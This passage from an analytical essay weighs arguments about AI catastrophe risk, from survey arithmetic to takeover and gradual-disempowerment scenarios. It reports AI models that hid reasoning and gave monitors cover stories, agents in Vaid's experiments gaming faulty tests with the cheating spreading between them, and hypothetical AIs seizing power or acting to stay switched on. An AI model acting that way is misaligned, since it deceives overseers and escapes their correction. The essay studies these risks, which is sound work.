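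Bates then had a computer produce 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each one, it picked a random respondent's answer to each question and multiplied the six answers together. He took the method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it to argue that we should not be surprised to find no sign of alien civilizations.

About half of the forecasts were below 3%, while around 5% of them were 50% or higher. Low results were common because the answers are multiplied together, so one low answer can make the product low even if the others are high. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% give 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product at 1.3%. Bates concluded that the risk is probably low, but that if it isn't, it may be much higher than people expect.

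His headline figure was 1.6%, but the ordinary average of the 5,000 forecasts was 9.65%. The half of the forecasts below 3% contributes at most 1.5 percentage points to that average, so more than 80% of it comes from the other half. The 7.6% of forecasts above 35% contribute at least 2.7 points, which is more than the headline figure.

The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. Readers of the forum version of *Dissolving AI Risk* objected that this is the wrong average for deciding how to act. One imagined a bet that wins $80 or loses $20, with a chance of winning that is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The overall chance of winning is 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a chance of only about 9%, so anyone who used it would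 wrongly refuse the bet.

Bates replied that the choice of average was a side issue and that people should look at the whole distribution. But the objection removes most of the case for a lower total, because if the answers to different questions are independent, the average of many random products is the product of the averages. When a reader asked him to check, Bates multiplied the ordinary averages and got 9.74%, almost the same as the result from his 5,000 forecasts. The distribution shows how much the forecasts vary, but replacing single numbers with distributions doesn't by itself lower the estimated probability of catastrophe.

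The random picking also mixed different people's answers, which removed any correlation between one person's answers. Some respondents were optimistic about several steps, and Bates called his method "incredibly brittle" in such cases. The method also gave extreme answers a lot of influence. After he removed the lowest 10% of estimates for each question, the headline figure rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

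His survey also provides some evidence about the multiple-stage fallacy. When he asked for the overall risk directly, the average answer was 23.2%, which he thought agreed well with the 18.7%. But when he multiplied each person's own six answers and averaged the results in the same way, he got about 2.3%. Either multiplying made the estimates far too low, or people answering directly had ignored how many things would have to go wrong.

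Bates compares AI risk to the risk of a house fire. A neighbourhood may have an average fire risk of 10% a year because a bad electrician wired some of the houses, which have a 50% risk, while the rest have a 1% risk. You would want to know who wired your house, because you would act very differently in each case. For the same reason, he wants funders to spend more on finding out whether AI risk is high or low, especially by studying whether people could contain a misaligned AI. But his readers pointed out that a low forecast may only reflect an optimistic respondent. If everybody in a survey says 50%, they may all think survival is a matter of luck, or they may all think AI is either very safe or very dangerous but not know which.

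### What the form of a model can settle

The form of a model limits its result. Carlsmith's total can't exceed 40% unless he raises both of the premises he put at 40%. In a disjunctive model, finding another route to catastrophe can't lower the total.

But either form can produce almost any total. Six steps give a 90% chance of catastrophe if each has a conditional probability of about 98%. Ten hurdles give Carlsmith's original 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe if humanity has about a 99.5% chance of clearing each one. Most people hesitate to give such extreme numbers, so someone who breaks catastrophe into steps will tend to estimate a lower risk than someone who does the same with survival. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli Lifland makes the related complaint that Carlsmith's premises encourage people to ask how humanity could avoid a catastrophe, when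 they should ask how it could reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely.

Estimating the risk in both forms would help expose this bias, but it would not show whether the danger is concentrated in a few scenarios or spread across many. Carlsmith's six steps all belong to one broad scenario, an AI takeover. Soares lists many more ways to fail, but he expects nearly all of them to end in the same kind of ruin.

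## The argument that many routes lead to one ending

Yudkowsky and Soares expect nearly every failure to end in the same catastrophe because they think the outcome depends on what a superhuman AI would want and what it could do. They think it would matter little which company built the AI or which mistake set it loose.

### From training to extinction

The argument starts from the fact that developers don't write an AI's goals. They begin with a huge network of random numbers, test what it does, and keep adjusting the numbers until it does well. Many different goals could produce the same good results. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. It may not care about red barns at all, and might instead like moving its arm in smooth patterns, seeing bright colours or getting approving looks, any of which would get the barn painted. A much more capable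 AI could satisfy the same preference in ways that have nothing to do with barns. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which favoured people who had many surviving children but produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception.

The second step is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and fewer opponents. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a short version of the case by one of their colleagues, illustrates this with a thought experiment. Suppose somebody randomly picked one of the plans that would succeed at some extremely ambitious task, such as copying a human brain into fast software. The colleague thinks carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, because such plans tend to include gathering resources and getting rid of threats. The AI would not have to hate people or be self-aware.

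Third, the AI would succeed. MIRI expects an AI that can do all the sciences to overtake people immediately or very soon. Evolution never selected humans for scientific ability, and people can hold only a few things in mind at once. Engineers, however, can design software for science and run it on more computers. Any one of several such advantages might be enough, so AI would reach human level and stay there while society adjusted only if it had none of them.

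The last step is that people die, mostly as a side effect. Their bodies, food, water and sunlight are resources the AI could use for something else, and people left alive might build a rival AI. In the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares say a rush to smarter-than-human AI would most likely end with the AI consuming the Earth in pursuit of some goal.

All four steps have to hold, so the argument is conjunctive even though it allows for many routes. Soares's list of things that must go right for humanity to survive is relevant only if something like these steps is true.

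### Predicting the result without the moves

A beginner who plays Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, can be sure she will lose without knowing how it will happen. If she could predict its moves, she could play as well as it does. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity's defeat by a superhuman AI is about as predictable as the beginner's.

Suppose the program has three equally good moves on each of forty turns. That allows 3⁴⁰, or about 12 quintillion, sequences of moves. The effective number of scenarios is enormous if we count each sequence separately, but barely more than 1 if we group them by result.

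MIRI quotes a listener, Jack Rabuck, who used this idea to explain why Yudkowsky and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had talked past each other in a four-hour interview. Patel kept calling Yudkowsky's conclusion "wild", which Rabuck took to mean both bad and complicated. Patel imagined that extinction required every event in a series to happen, while Yudkowsky thought this was true of survival. Patel also asked what would happen along the way. Yudkowsky could make few predictions, because if most paths lead to the same outcome, knowing the outcome doesn't help much in predicting the path.

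However, the argument is hard to check in advance. A forecast that named the steps to disaster would become less credible if those steps didn't happen, but this argument is compatible with almost anything that happens before the disaster. We also know that Stockfish beats beginners because it has done so many times, whereas nobody has seen a superhuman AI compete with humanity. People might also be able to switch off an AI, which the rules of chess don't let a player do to her opponent.

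### Partial and strange outcomes

People often respond by suggesting stranger endings, in which the AI cares about people a little or keeps some of them alive for its own reasons. In the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss many such cases and explain why they are unlikely and why most would still be catastrophic. They consider these "niche" cases a distraction from the most likely result. If a friend lifts a vial of poison to her lips, you shout that she will die, without mentioning that a brilliant doctor might find a miracle cure that left her paralysed from the neck down. Yudkowsky and Soares say the title of their book is a warning of this kind and doesn't express complete certainty.

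This is a reasonable reply to someone deciding whether to build the AI. If nearly all the outcomes are terrible, the differences between them hardly affect the decision. The reply is less convincing as a claim about probability, because many niche outcomes can add up. The comparison also depends on the vial containing poison, which critics dispute.

### How much rests on this one argument

In a 2023 talk, the researcher Katja Grace said there were many scenarios in which AI destroys the future, but she focused on one, in which AI agents with bad goals take control. (An agent here is a system that acts to achieve its goals.) She thought the argument for this scenario was the main reason some people give very high probabilities of doom.

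Her own estimate was much lower than theirs. She treated thinking as a resource and asked how much of it would serve bad goals. She guessed that agents would do 28% of all AI thinking, could use half of their own thinking as they liked, and would gain control of a fifth of the thinking done by other AI systems. If half of the agents had bad goals, the share of AI thinking that served those goals would be

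(0.28 × 0.5 + 0.72 × 0.2) × 0.5 ≈ 14%.

Grace then replaced the single numbers with distributions, and found a 27% chance that bad goals would have more thinking behind them than good ones. She lowered this to 18%, partly because agents with different bad goals would get in one another's way and AI systems might not be able to own property. Her probability of doom from all causes was 19%. If the two figures are comparable, all other scenarios together added only about one percentage point, so her view was as concentrated on one scenario as that of Yudkowsky and Soares, though her total was far lower. She warned that she had made the numbers up and might change them the next day.

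### Whether it needs a sudden jump

Early arguments about AI risk often involved a single "seed AI" that improved itself into a superintelligence extremely quickly. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes a sudden jump in ability from progress that is fast but continuous. The four steps don't strictly require either kind of progress, only that AI becomes far more capable than people before anybody has learned to control its goals. But slower progress would make that less likely, because people would have more time and more accidents to learn from. It would probably also produce several AIs of similar strength, none of which could easily defeat all the others.

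In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gave new data on the speed of progress. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organization that tests AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

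Loss can fall faster without a matching jump in ability. According to Techkoll, two indexes of what models can do show no matching break in trend, and the speed-up in Anthropic's loss is less clear. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed during the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when nearly all the company's progress came from later training. Loss therefore missed a period of large gains and may exaggerate the next one. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured it.

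The faster fall may also have an ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research at once, with plenty of computing power to spare. If so, some of the acceleration came from catching up and won't continue.

METR has more direct evidence from Anthropic, where it studied how much AI speeds up AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimated the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If nobody deliberately slows down, Lifland and his colleagues now expect 2027 to bring a superhuman AI researcher, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human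 researchers without AI. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

AI progress might not keep accelerating even once AI does all AI research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he became much more confident that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence, which he calls "far from inevitable". Experiments require computing power, and a shortage of it could still slow research later.

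Fast progress somewhat supports the concentrated view, because it leaves less time to learn how to control an AI's goals. But a single decisive event would also require one system, or a group of cooperating systems, to get far ahead of everyone else. We can't tell from growth rates at two companies whether that will happen, especially if both are speeding up together.

### Whether the goals would be indifferent to people

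The thought experiment about random plans is a counting argument, so it faces Belrose and Pope's objection. Developers don't pick plans at random. MIRI replies that current training is closer to a random pick than to a choice by wise people, because developers can reward good behaviour but can't directly design what produces it.

Grace wasn't persuaded by the argument from the number of possible goals. She pointed out that people manage to make cars, even though only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of metal are cars. She also noted that AI draws very accurate human faces, and thought it might learn her values more accurately than she could write them down.

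The commenter titotal, who noticed the missing step in Soares's list, has argued that the second step works only for an AI that pursues a fixed goal without limit. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to conquer the planet, but one whose goal is to do a reasonably good job of making paperclips in a practical amount of time doesn't. People are intelligent too, and titotal thinks most of them wouldn't tear the Earth apart even with godlike power.

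One answer, which Grace mentions, is that if some AIs have short-term goals and others have long-term ones, the second group will gather the resources and may be the only ones that matter in fifty years. Experiments also provide some evidence that training can produce the wrong goal. The AI 2027 team describe a small network that learned to find cheese in virtual mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it to the corner. Its good behaviour in training had hidden a different goal, though not a dangerous one. The reviewer whose p(doom) is 2.6% thinks developers can avoid such mistakes by training AI in many different environments, which evolution never did on purpose.

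The goals could also fall somewhere in between. An AI that cared slightly about people might leave them a small share of the world's resources and keep control of the rest. The result would be disempowerment instead of extinction.

### Whether a flawed system could win

titotal's best-known objection is about ability. Pessimists often picture all possible AIs as a target with a small bullseye of safe ones, which developers will probably miss. titotal adds a second target, whose bullseye contains the AIs that could conquer the world. An AI destroys humanity only if it misses the first bullseye and hits the second.

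| | Could not conquer the world | Could conquer the world |
|---|---|---|
| Does not want to | A flawed tool | A friendly superpower |
| Wants to | A warning shot | Extinction or enslavement |

titotal expects dangerous AIs to be warning shots for a long time. All humans have flaws and all complex programs have bugs, and training removes mainly the ones that affect the job. The chess champion Bobby Fischer believed in conspiracy theories that did his chess no harm. Conquest would probably also involve problems that no AI could solve by thought alone, such as how newly designed proteins behave. It would have to run experiments, which take time and might attract attention. An AI might even attack too early, as in Sotala's scenario.

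In one of titotal's stories, each AI has a one-in-a-million chance of being friendly and a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to take over, so almost all are hostile but beatable. Each round of failed attacks leads people to do more safety research and monitor AI more closely, until half of new AIs are friendly and takeover is still as hard as before. The numbers are invented, but the story illustrates how the order of events could determine the outcome.

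Readers made two main replies. One was that companies will train AI in strategy, cybersecurity, persuasion and running large organizations, and that these skills are much more relevant to conquest than chess skill is to judging conspiracy theories. The other was that if one AI fails to destroy the world, people will build a more capable one. titotal answered that the route affects the ending. After an attack that killed ten million people, the next hostile AI might face strict regulation and a thousand friendly AIs of equal strength. If so, the chess comparison is misleading, because humanity could learn from a failed attack and gain stronger allies before the next one, while a beginner can't do that in the middle of a game.

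The most relevant recent evidence is Mills's (2026) report for the news site Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or gave monitors a "cover story". The models had also improved quickly in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research at the same time, which counts against titotal's prediction that specialized systems would beat general ones.

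The report also undermines the reviewer's argument that if AIs were dangerous by default, we should already have seen them consider a takeover in their written reasoning. If models can disguise their reasoning, the absence of such plans is weaker evidence of safety.

But getting around the restrictions in a test is far easier than defeating humanity. Mills says the models had not yet surpassed people in virtually every field, and the sources disagreed about whether the problem could be fixed. A model might also break rules only because cheating raised its score. An AI that nobody can contain makes several scenarios more likely, including a failed attack that serves as a warning. The report is therefore stronger evidence of a real danger than of a single decisive event.

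### How the disputed steps affect the division

The reviewer's 2.6% comes from a conjunctive model, in which each probability supposes that the earlier protections have failed.

| What has to happen | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds superintelligent agents | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training leaves them catastrophically misaligned | 30% | 27% |
| Better methods don't solve the problem | 30% | 8.1% |
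| People don't shut the AI down after near misses | 40% | 3.2% |
| The AI can kill or disempower everyone | 80% | 2.6% |

Yudkowsky and Soares would dispute most of these numbers. They accept that there may be warning shots but doubt that people will respond well without preparation. They note that COVID-19 didn't lead to stricter safety rules for laboratories. The reviewer expects a much stronger reaction if an AI kills millions of people or takes over a city, since many countries turned against nuclear power after Chernobyl. The warnings so far have been much smaller. After the problems that Mills describes, OpenAI cited new safety requirements and Anthropic cited a delay in training, but neither said it would stop.

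One reader objected that mistakes in the steps are likely to be related. The reviewer had already made the probabilities conditional, but gave better methods the same 70% chance of success as ordinary training, even though the failure of ordinary training would suggest that the problem was hard. Lowering that chance to 30% for better methods would make the total 6%.

The reviewer's estimate for other AI routes was about 8%. If the reviewer became certain that neither ordinary training nor better methods would let developers control an AI's goals, and changed nothing else, the probability of catastrophe from misaligned AI would rise from 2.6% to 29%, and its share of the combined risk from a quarter to almost four-fifths. That one change would lead the reviewer to the concentrated view. To reach the more than 90% that Soares gave in 2022, the reviewer would also have to be nearly sure that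 somebody will build the AI, that nobody will shut it down in time, and that it will win.

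## The argument that catastrophe would be gradual or entangled

The reviewer's 2.6% is the chance that misaligned superintelligence defeats humanity. People could also lose control without being defeated, by handing more and more of the world's work to AI systems with slightly wrong goals. Civilization could also fail while people were still in charge, if a series of smaller harms made one another worse. If these routes are likely enough, the danger is much less concentrated than Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

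### Takeover without a sudden jump

*Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) sorts seven well-known stories about AI takeover by speed (whether AI abilities jump much faster than past progress would suggest), by how many AI systems take over, and by whether the misalignment is outer or inner. In outer misalignment, developers train an AI for the wrong goal and it learns that goal. In inner misalignment, it learns a different goal from the one it was trained for, like the small network that went to the corner of the maze and ignored the cheese.

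| Scenario | Sudden jump? | Systems that take over | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Yes | One | Outer or inner |
| Flash economy | Yes, over several months | Several | Outer |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | No | Many | Outer, fairly mild |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | No | Many | Outer, worse |
| Production web | No | Many | Outer, severe |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | No | Many | Inner |
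| Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage | No | One | Outer or inner |

In the classic "brain in a box" story, one AI quickly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. Five of the seven scenarios involve no sudden jump, so evidence of steady progress would not rule out a takeover.

In the first part of *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines companies and governments using AI for law enforcement, manufacturing and management. They train it on things they can measure, such as reported crime, reported life satisfaction and wealth on paper. The systems become very good at improving these numbers, which over time become worse measures of what people care about. Some people warn about this, but anyone who stopped using the systems would fall behind. Humans lose control gradually rather than on a particular day. Clarke and Martin guess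 there is about an even chance that the systems would leave some humans alone, because it would be hard to kill everyone without ruining the numbers.

Christiano's second part starts in the same way, but the systems learn goals, such as staying switched on, that are unrelated to the ones their developers trained them for. While they are weak, the best way to stay switched on is to obey. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack disrupts a few of them. Their failures put other systems into situations that training never prepared them for, and those systems fail too. After years of build-up, people could lose control quickly, and when the cascade ends they face powerful AIs that they can't get rid of.

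Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, describes a production web of AI systems that people have trained to produce as much as possible, rather than to please anyone. The systems eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen, so human extinction is the only likely outcome. In his flash economy, a faster version, several systems become superintelligent within months. Each runs an industry, and they divide the planet among themselves to avoid fighting. In the first year, many people get free housing and food. By the second, everyone depends on the machine economy, countries that try to slow it down fall behind, and the factories are too well defended to attack.

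The slow scenarios need a reason for people to keep using these systems. AIs with bad goals would probably cause accidents before they were strong enough to take over, and the worse their goals, the more accidents there would be. Clarke and Martin explain the continued use by competition, which would have to be especially fierce in the production web. Quick fixes after each accident might solve the problem, or they might only delay it until the systems were more powerful.

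These stories describe more routes to catastrophe but few additional independent causes. All seven require highly capable AI systems that pursue goals people don't share. A reliable way to give AI the right goals would therefore prevent nearly all of them. That includes the brain in a box and Christiano's two scenarios, which researchers surveyed in 2020 thought together made up about half of the danger.

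### Damage that builds up

Under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, small harms weaken society until a shock makes it collapse permanently. She illustrates this with an imagined collapse in 2040. She treats the economy, politics and the military as connected systems, so trouble in one spreads to the others. Some problems also reinforce themselves. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democracy further.

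When the power fails on three continents, each earlier harm makes the blackout worse. Markets crash because AI had already made them unstable. People riot, and years of fake video have left them too distrustful to work together on restoring order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more mistakes as conditions change. A society without the earlier damage would be much more likely to restore power.

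Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes a similar case from deliberately cautious assumptions. He assumes that power stays divided among many people and institutions, that change is slow enough for people to respond, and that nobody builds an AI that would conquer the world to achieve some simple goal. He still assumes that AI becomes very capable and spreads through the economy, the military and research. He then argues for three claims, which he calls HARMS, INTERACTION and CATASTROPHE.

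HARMS is the claim that AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm. Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents, unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. He recognizes that anyone could lengthen such a list by splitting its items, for instance into disinformation spread on Monday and disinformation spread on Tuesday, and he asks only that the division be natural and useful.

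INTERACTION is the claim that the harms together do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. Two harms can combine directly, as when hackers steal the design of a weapon that AI helped develop. But Bales puts more weight on how several of these harms would reduce society's ability to deal with problems of any kind. CATASTROPHE is the claim that the combined damage would be large enough to cause an existential catastrophe, or to be one.

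Bales is most worried about feedback loops that lose strength slowly or not at all. A simple model shows why. Suppose a shock does an amount of harm h, and each round of consequences does r times as much harm as the round before. If r is less than 1, the total is

h + rh + r²h + … = h / (1 − r).

The total is twice the original harm if r is 0.5 and ten times if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the harm keeps growing until something changes. A small loss in society's ability to respond could therefore greatly increase the total harm if r were already close to 1, but would barely increase it if r were close to 0.

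### One chain of harms

Bales's mechanisms can form a chain that starts with job losses. Companies use AI to replace office workers. Wages fall, and a larger share of income goes to people who own property and businesses. Many people who expected to join the elite can't. Frustrated, they have a reason to overthrow the existing elite, and they can recruit supporters from an alienated public. Bales draws on Peter Turchin and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue in different ways that rising inequality can cause chronic unrest.

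Alienated people may also be easier to mislead with cheap, personalized disinformation. Voters stop agreeing on basic facts, including whether AI is causing their problems, and governments struggle to pass laws about AI. Meanwhile, small groups use AI to attack hospitals and power grids. The WannaCry cyberattack alone cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Frequent attacks would use up money and staff, as COVID-19 did, and leave less for helping the unemployed or preparing for the next attack.

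The richest people have the most power to fix these problems but the least reason to, because they have private hospitals and gated communities and so notice the problems least. Finally, a faction seizes a weakened government and uses AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to stay in power, while its opponents are too divided to stop it. If its rule never ends, humanity may have lost its long-term potential even though most people are still alive.

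This exact chain is unlikely, like any detailed story, but Bales's argument doesn't depend on it. The attacks could come before the unemployment, or a disastrous accident could replace both, and society would still become less able to respond.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Institutions might also stop serving people even if there is no crisis. Kulveit and colleagues think economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because institutions have always needed human work. This need is easy to overlook because nobody has seen institutions that can do without it.

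Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of it for more than a century. Farmers, drivers and baristas provide coffee because they want wages, and a customer can pay for it because somebody wants her work too. If AI did all these jobs more cheaply, most of the money would no longer go to workers, and businesses would have less reason to make what workers want. People might not see this coming. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified projection in which wages rise for a while as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

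Governments depend on people for taxes, administration and defence. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by taxes on AI companies to today's rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. Rentier states need little tax from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. But even a dictator needs soldiers and police, and they might refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces could remove that limit, and AI surveillance could detect a revolt before it began.

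The harm a culture can do is similarly limited, because an ideology that ruined the communities that believed in it would usually die out with them. If AI systems could keep the ideology going by themselves, it could harm people far more and still spread.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces the economic part of this argument to a short sequence: AI becomes more capable, businesses adopt it widely, people lose their jobs, and then they can't afford to survive. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a basic income, which would seem to prevent the last step, would shift the burden onto the state. Citizens living on government payments would have few taxes to withhold and could have their income cut off, so they would depend on the goodwill of a government that no longer needed them.

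Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked, so controlling AI goals wouldn't be enough to prevent it. That makes it an addition to the takeover scenarios. The danger is still fairly concentrated in one sense, because the economy, the state and culture all fail for the same reason, which is that AI replaces human work and thought. This kind of catastrophe could therefore have a single main cause without any sudden event.

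### Whether bad behaviour spreads between AI systems

Researchers can test whether AI systems make one another worse, even though they can't run a controlled experiment on the collapse of a society. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks aimed at the test and told the agent to report a task that it couldn't complete. An honest agent would either fail the test or report it, while a dishonest one might write a program that recognized the test and printed the expected answer.

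Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a shared record of one another's work. Once a teammate's cheat appeared there as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, which lowered the rate, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

Cheating could also start without an example. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

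Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and one agent in every network was a planted cheater. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds where honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% where they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

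These results support the idea behind INTERACTION, since agents that mostly behaved well alone behaved badly together. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one). But the difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on their second problem.

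The choice of model mattered too. Fourteen of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases when Vaid showed it an accepted cheat. The world might therefore be more fragile if it relied on copies of one model than if it used several.

Timing was just as important. In one experiment with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two. But once the system had marked a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning. In the simple model, this means early warnings kept r low, while late ones mostly failed to. The harm was trivial, and the experiments don't show whether more serious misbehaviour would spread as easily.

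### Whether societies would recover

Many civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh answers this objection by arguing that the modern world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of disruption from COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can reach everyone, but much weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because most economies and supply chains recovered.

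Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe only the feedback that makes things worse. People usually fight back when a new technology threatens their living. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, rural rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded rules on AI in 2023. Many of the people who lose work to AI will be skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize. Countries would also respond differently, so a decline in one might not become global. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese government has tighter control over how companies use AI.

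Resistance doesn't always work, though. Jedlička admits that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make revolts easier to suppress. Jedlička also thinks that people's expectations of very powerful AI could cause major conflict before it arrives. If he is right, a smooth slide into powerlessness is less likely, but there are more ways for things to go wrong as well as right.

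A computer security scare in October 2026 gave some evidence about how quickly people can respond to a shared weakness. Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, could let an attacker run code on somebody else's server. Because the flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, were in the language itself, they potentially exposed sites built on WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, according to Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026). Technical details leaked before the fixes came out on October 21.

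Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dated the first attempted attacks to October 17 and reported "mass activity" soon after the fixes. By October 26, one group's monitoring systems had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from 70 countries. But there were still no reports of widespread exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. One researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks, all on decoy servers he had made easy to break into. The security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its claim that an attack on a European government agency was related to the flaws.

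Shared software exposed many sites at once, but it also let people protect many at once. Kerner (2026), in *PHP2Shell explained*, describes mass patching around the world. On the day the fixes came out, Stewart (2026), in *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*, told WordPress.com customers that they didn't need to do anything. Jedlička says the gradual scenarios leave out this kind of corrective feedback.

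Some luck was also involved. The security firm Trail of Bits had developed an attack that it said worked on standard servers, and had kept it private. Many servers were still running outdated versions of PHP, and in November *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw that reopened the attack path. More importantly, PHP2Shell happened when companies and governments could still respond, so we can't infer from it what would happen after the years of damage that Kasirzadeh imagines.

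The case for permanent harm is stronger for a loss of control than for a collapse. Survivors of a collapse would have strong reasons to rebuild, so Kasirzadeh needs to explain what would permanently stop them. Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that ignore people but keep working and can resist attempts to change them. Past institutions that failed to meet people's basic needs eventually fell apart because they relied on those people, but AI could end that reliance.

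### Whether a takeover would come first

A slow decline can destroy humanity's future only if nothing faster does it first. Suppose people would gradually lose control over 30 years, and a sudden takeover has a 5% chance in each of those years. The chance of getting through all 30 years without a takeover would be 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. At a 1% yearly chance, it would be about 74%.

Bales finished his paper in February 2025, before the recent acceleration in AI research. If that acceleration continues, his assumption that people can keep up with the pace of change will be harder to defend. He points out that how people handle such a period could matter a great deal even if it were short. Faster progress would also shorten the gradual route, because AI would replace workers and officials sooner. If losing control took 10 years instead of 30, the chance of avoiding a sudden takeover before then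 would be 60%, even with a yearly risk of 5%.

Decline could also help a takeover succeed. Bales thinks that if society were already in crisis, there would be less reason for the common doubts that an AI would be powerful enough to defeat humanity or reckless enough to try. By then, a few powerful people might have put AI systems in charge of armies and large parts of the economy. An AI would need less ability to take the remaining power and would risk less by trying. People who couldn't agree on basic facts would be slower to notice the danger and stop it. In Christiano's second story, the AIs similarly take control when a shock has left people vulnerable.

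An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the division between gradual and sudden catastrophe. Suppose a polycrisis is 50% likely, and the chance of an AI takeover is 12% with one and 4% without. The overall chance of a takeover is then 8%, and preventing the polycrisis would reduce it to 4%, so half of the risk depends on the gradual decline. But someone who sorted these catastrophes by how they ended would call them all takeovers.

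### Whether plausible means likely

Bales mostly sets aside the good that AI could do, because he wants to understand how things could go badly wrong. He mentions that AI could help people find security flaws, detect disinformation and run governments better, that higher productivity could create new jobs, and that a frightening accident could lead to better regulation. He compares his approach to the way NASA studies how a space mission could fail, without having to prove that any of the failures will happen.

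This is a sensible way to find dangers, and it doesn't undermine Bales's conclusion, which is only that a catastrophic polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve more study. But it would be a serious mistake in an estimate of probability, because an estimate has to include the responses and benefits that might keep the harms under control, as the fixes for PHP did. Bales accepts that a full evaluation of his model would need to show that the benefits of AI won't prevent the harms.

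Bales gives no probability. Ana put the chance of a catastrophe from several combined crises at 0.1%, and Ben at 3%. Bales's argument gives both of them a reason not to put it at zero, but they can't use it to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

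## Attempts to list every route to catastrophe

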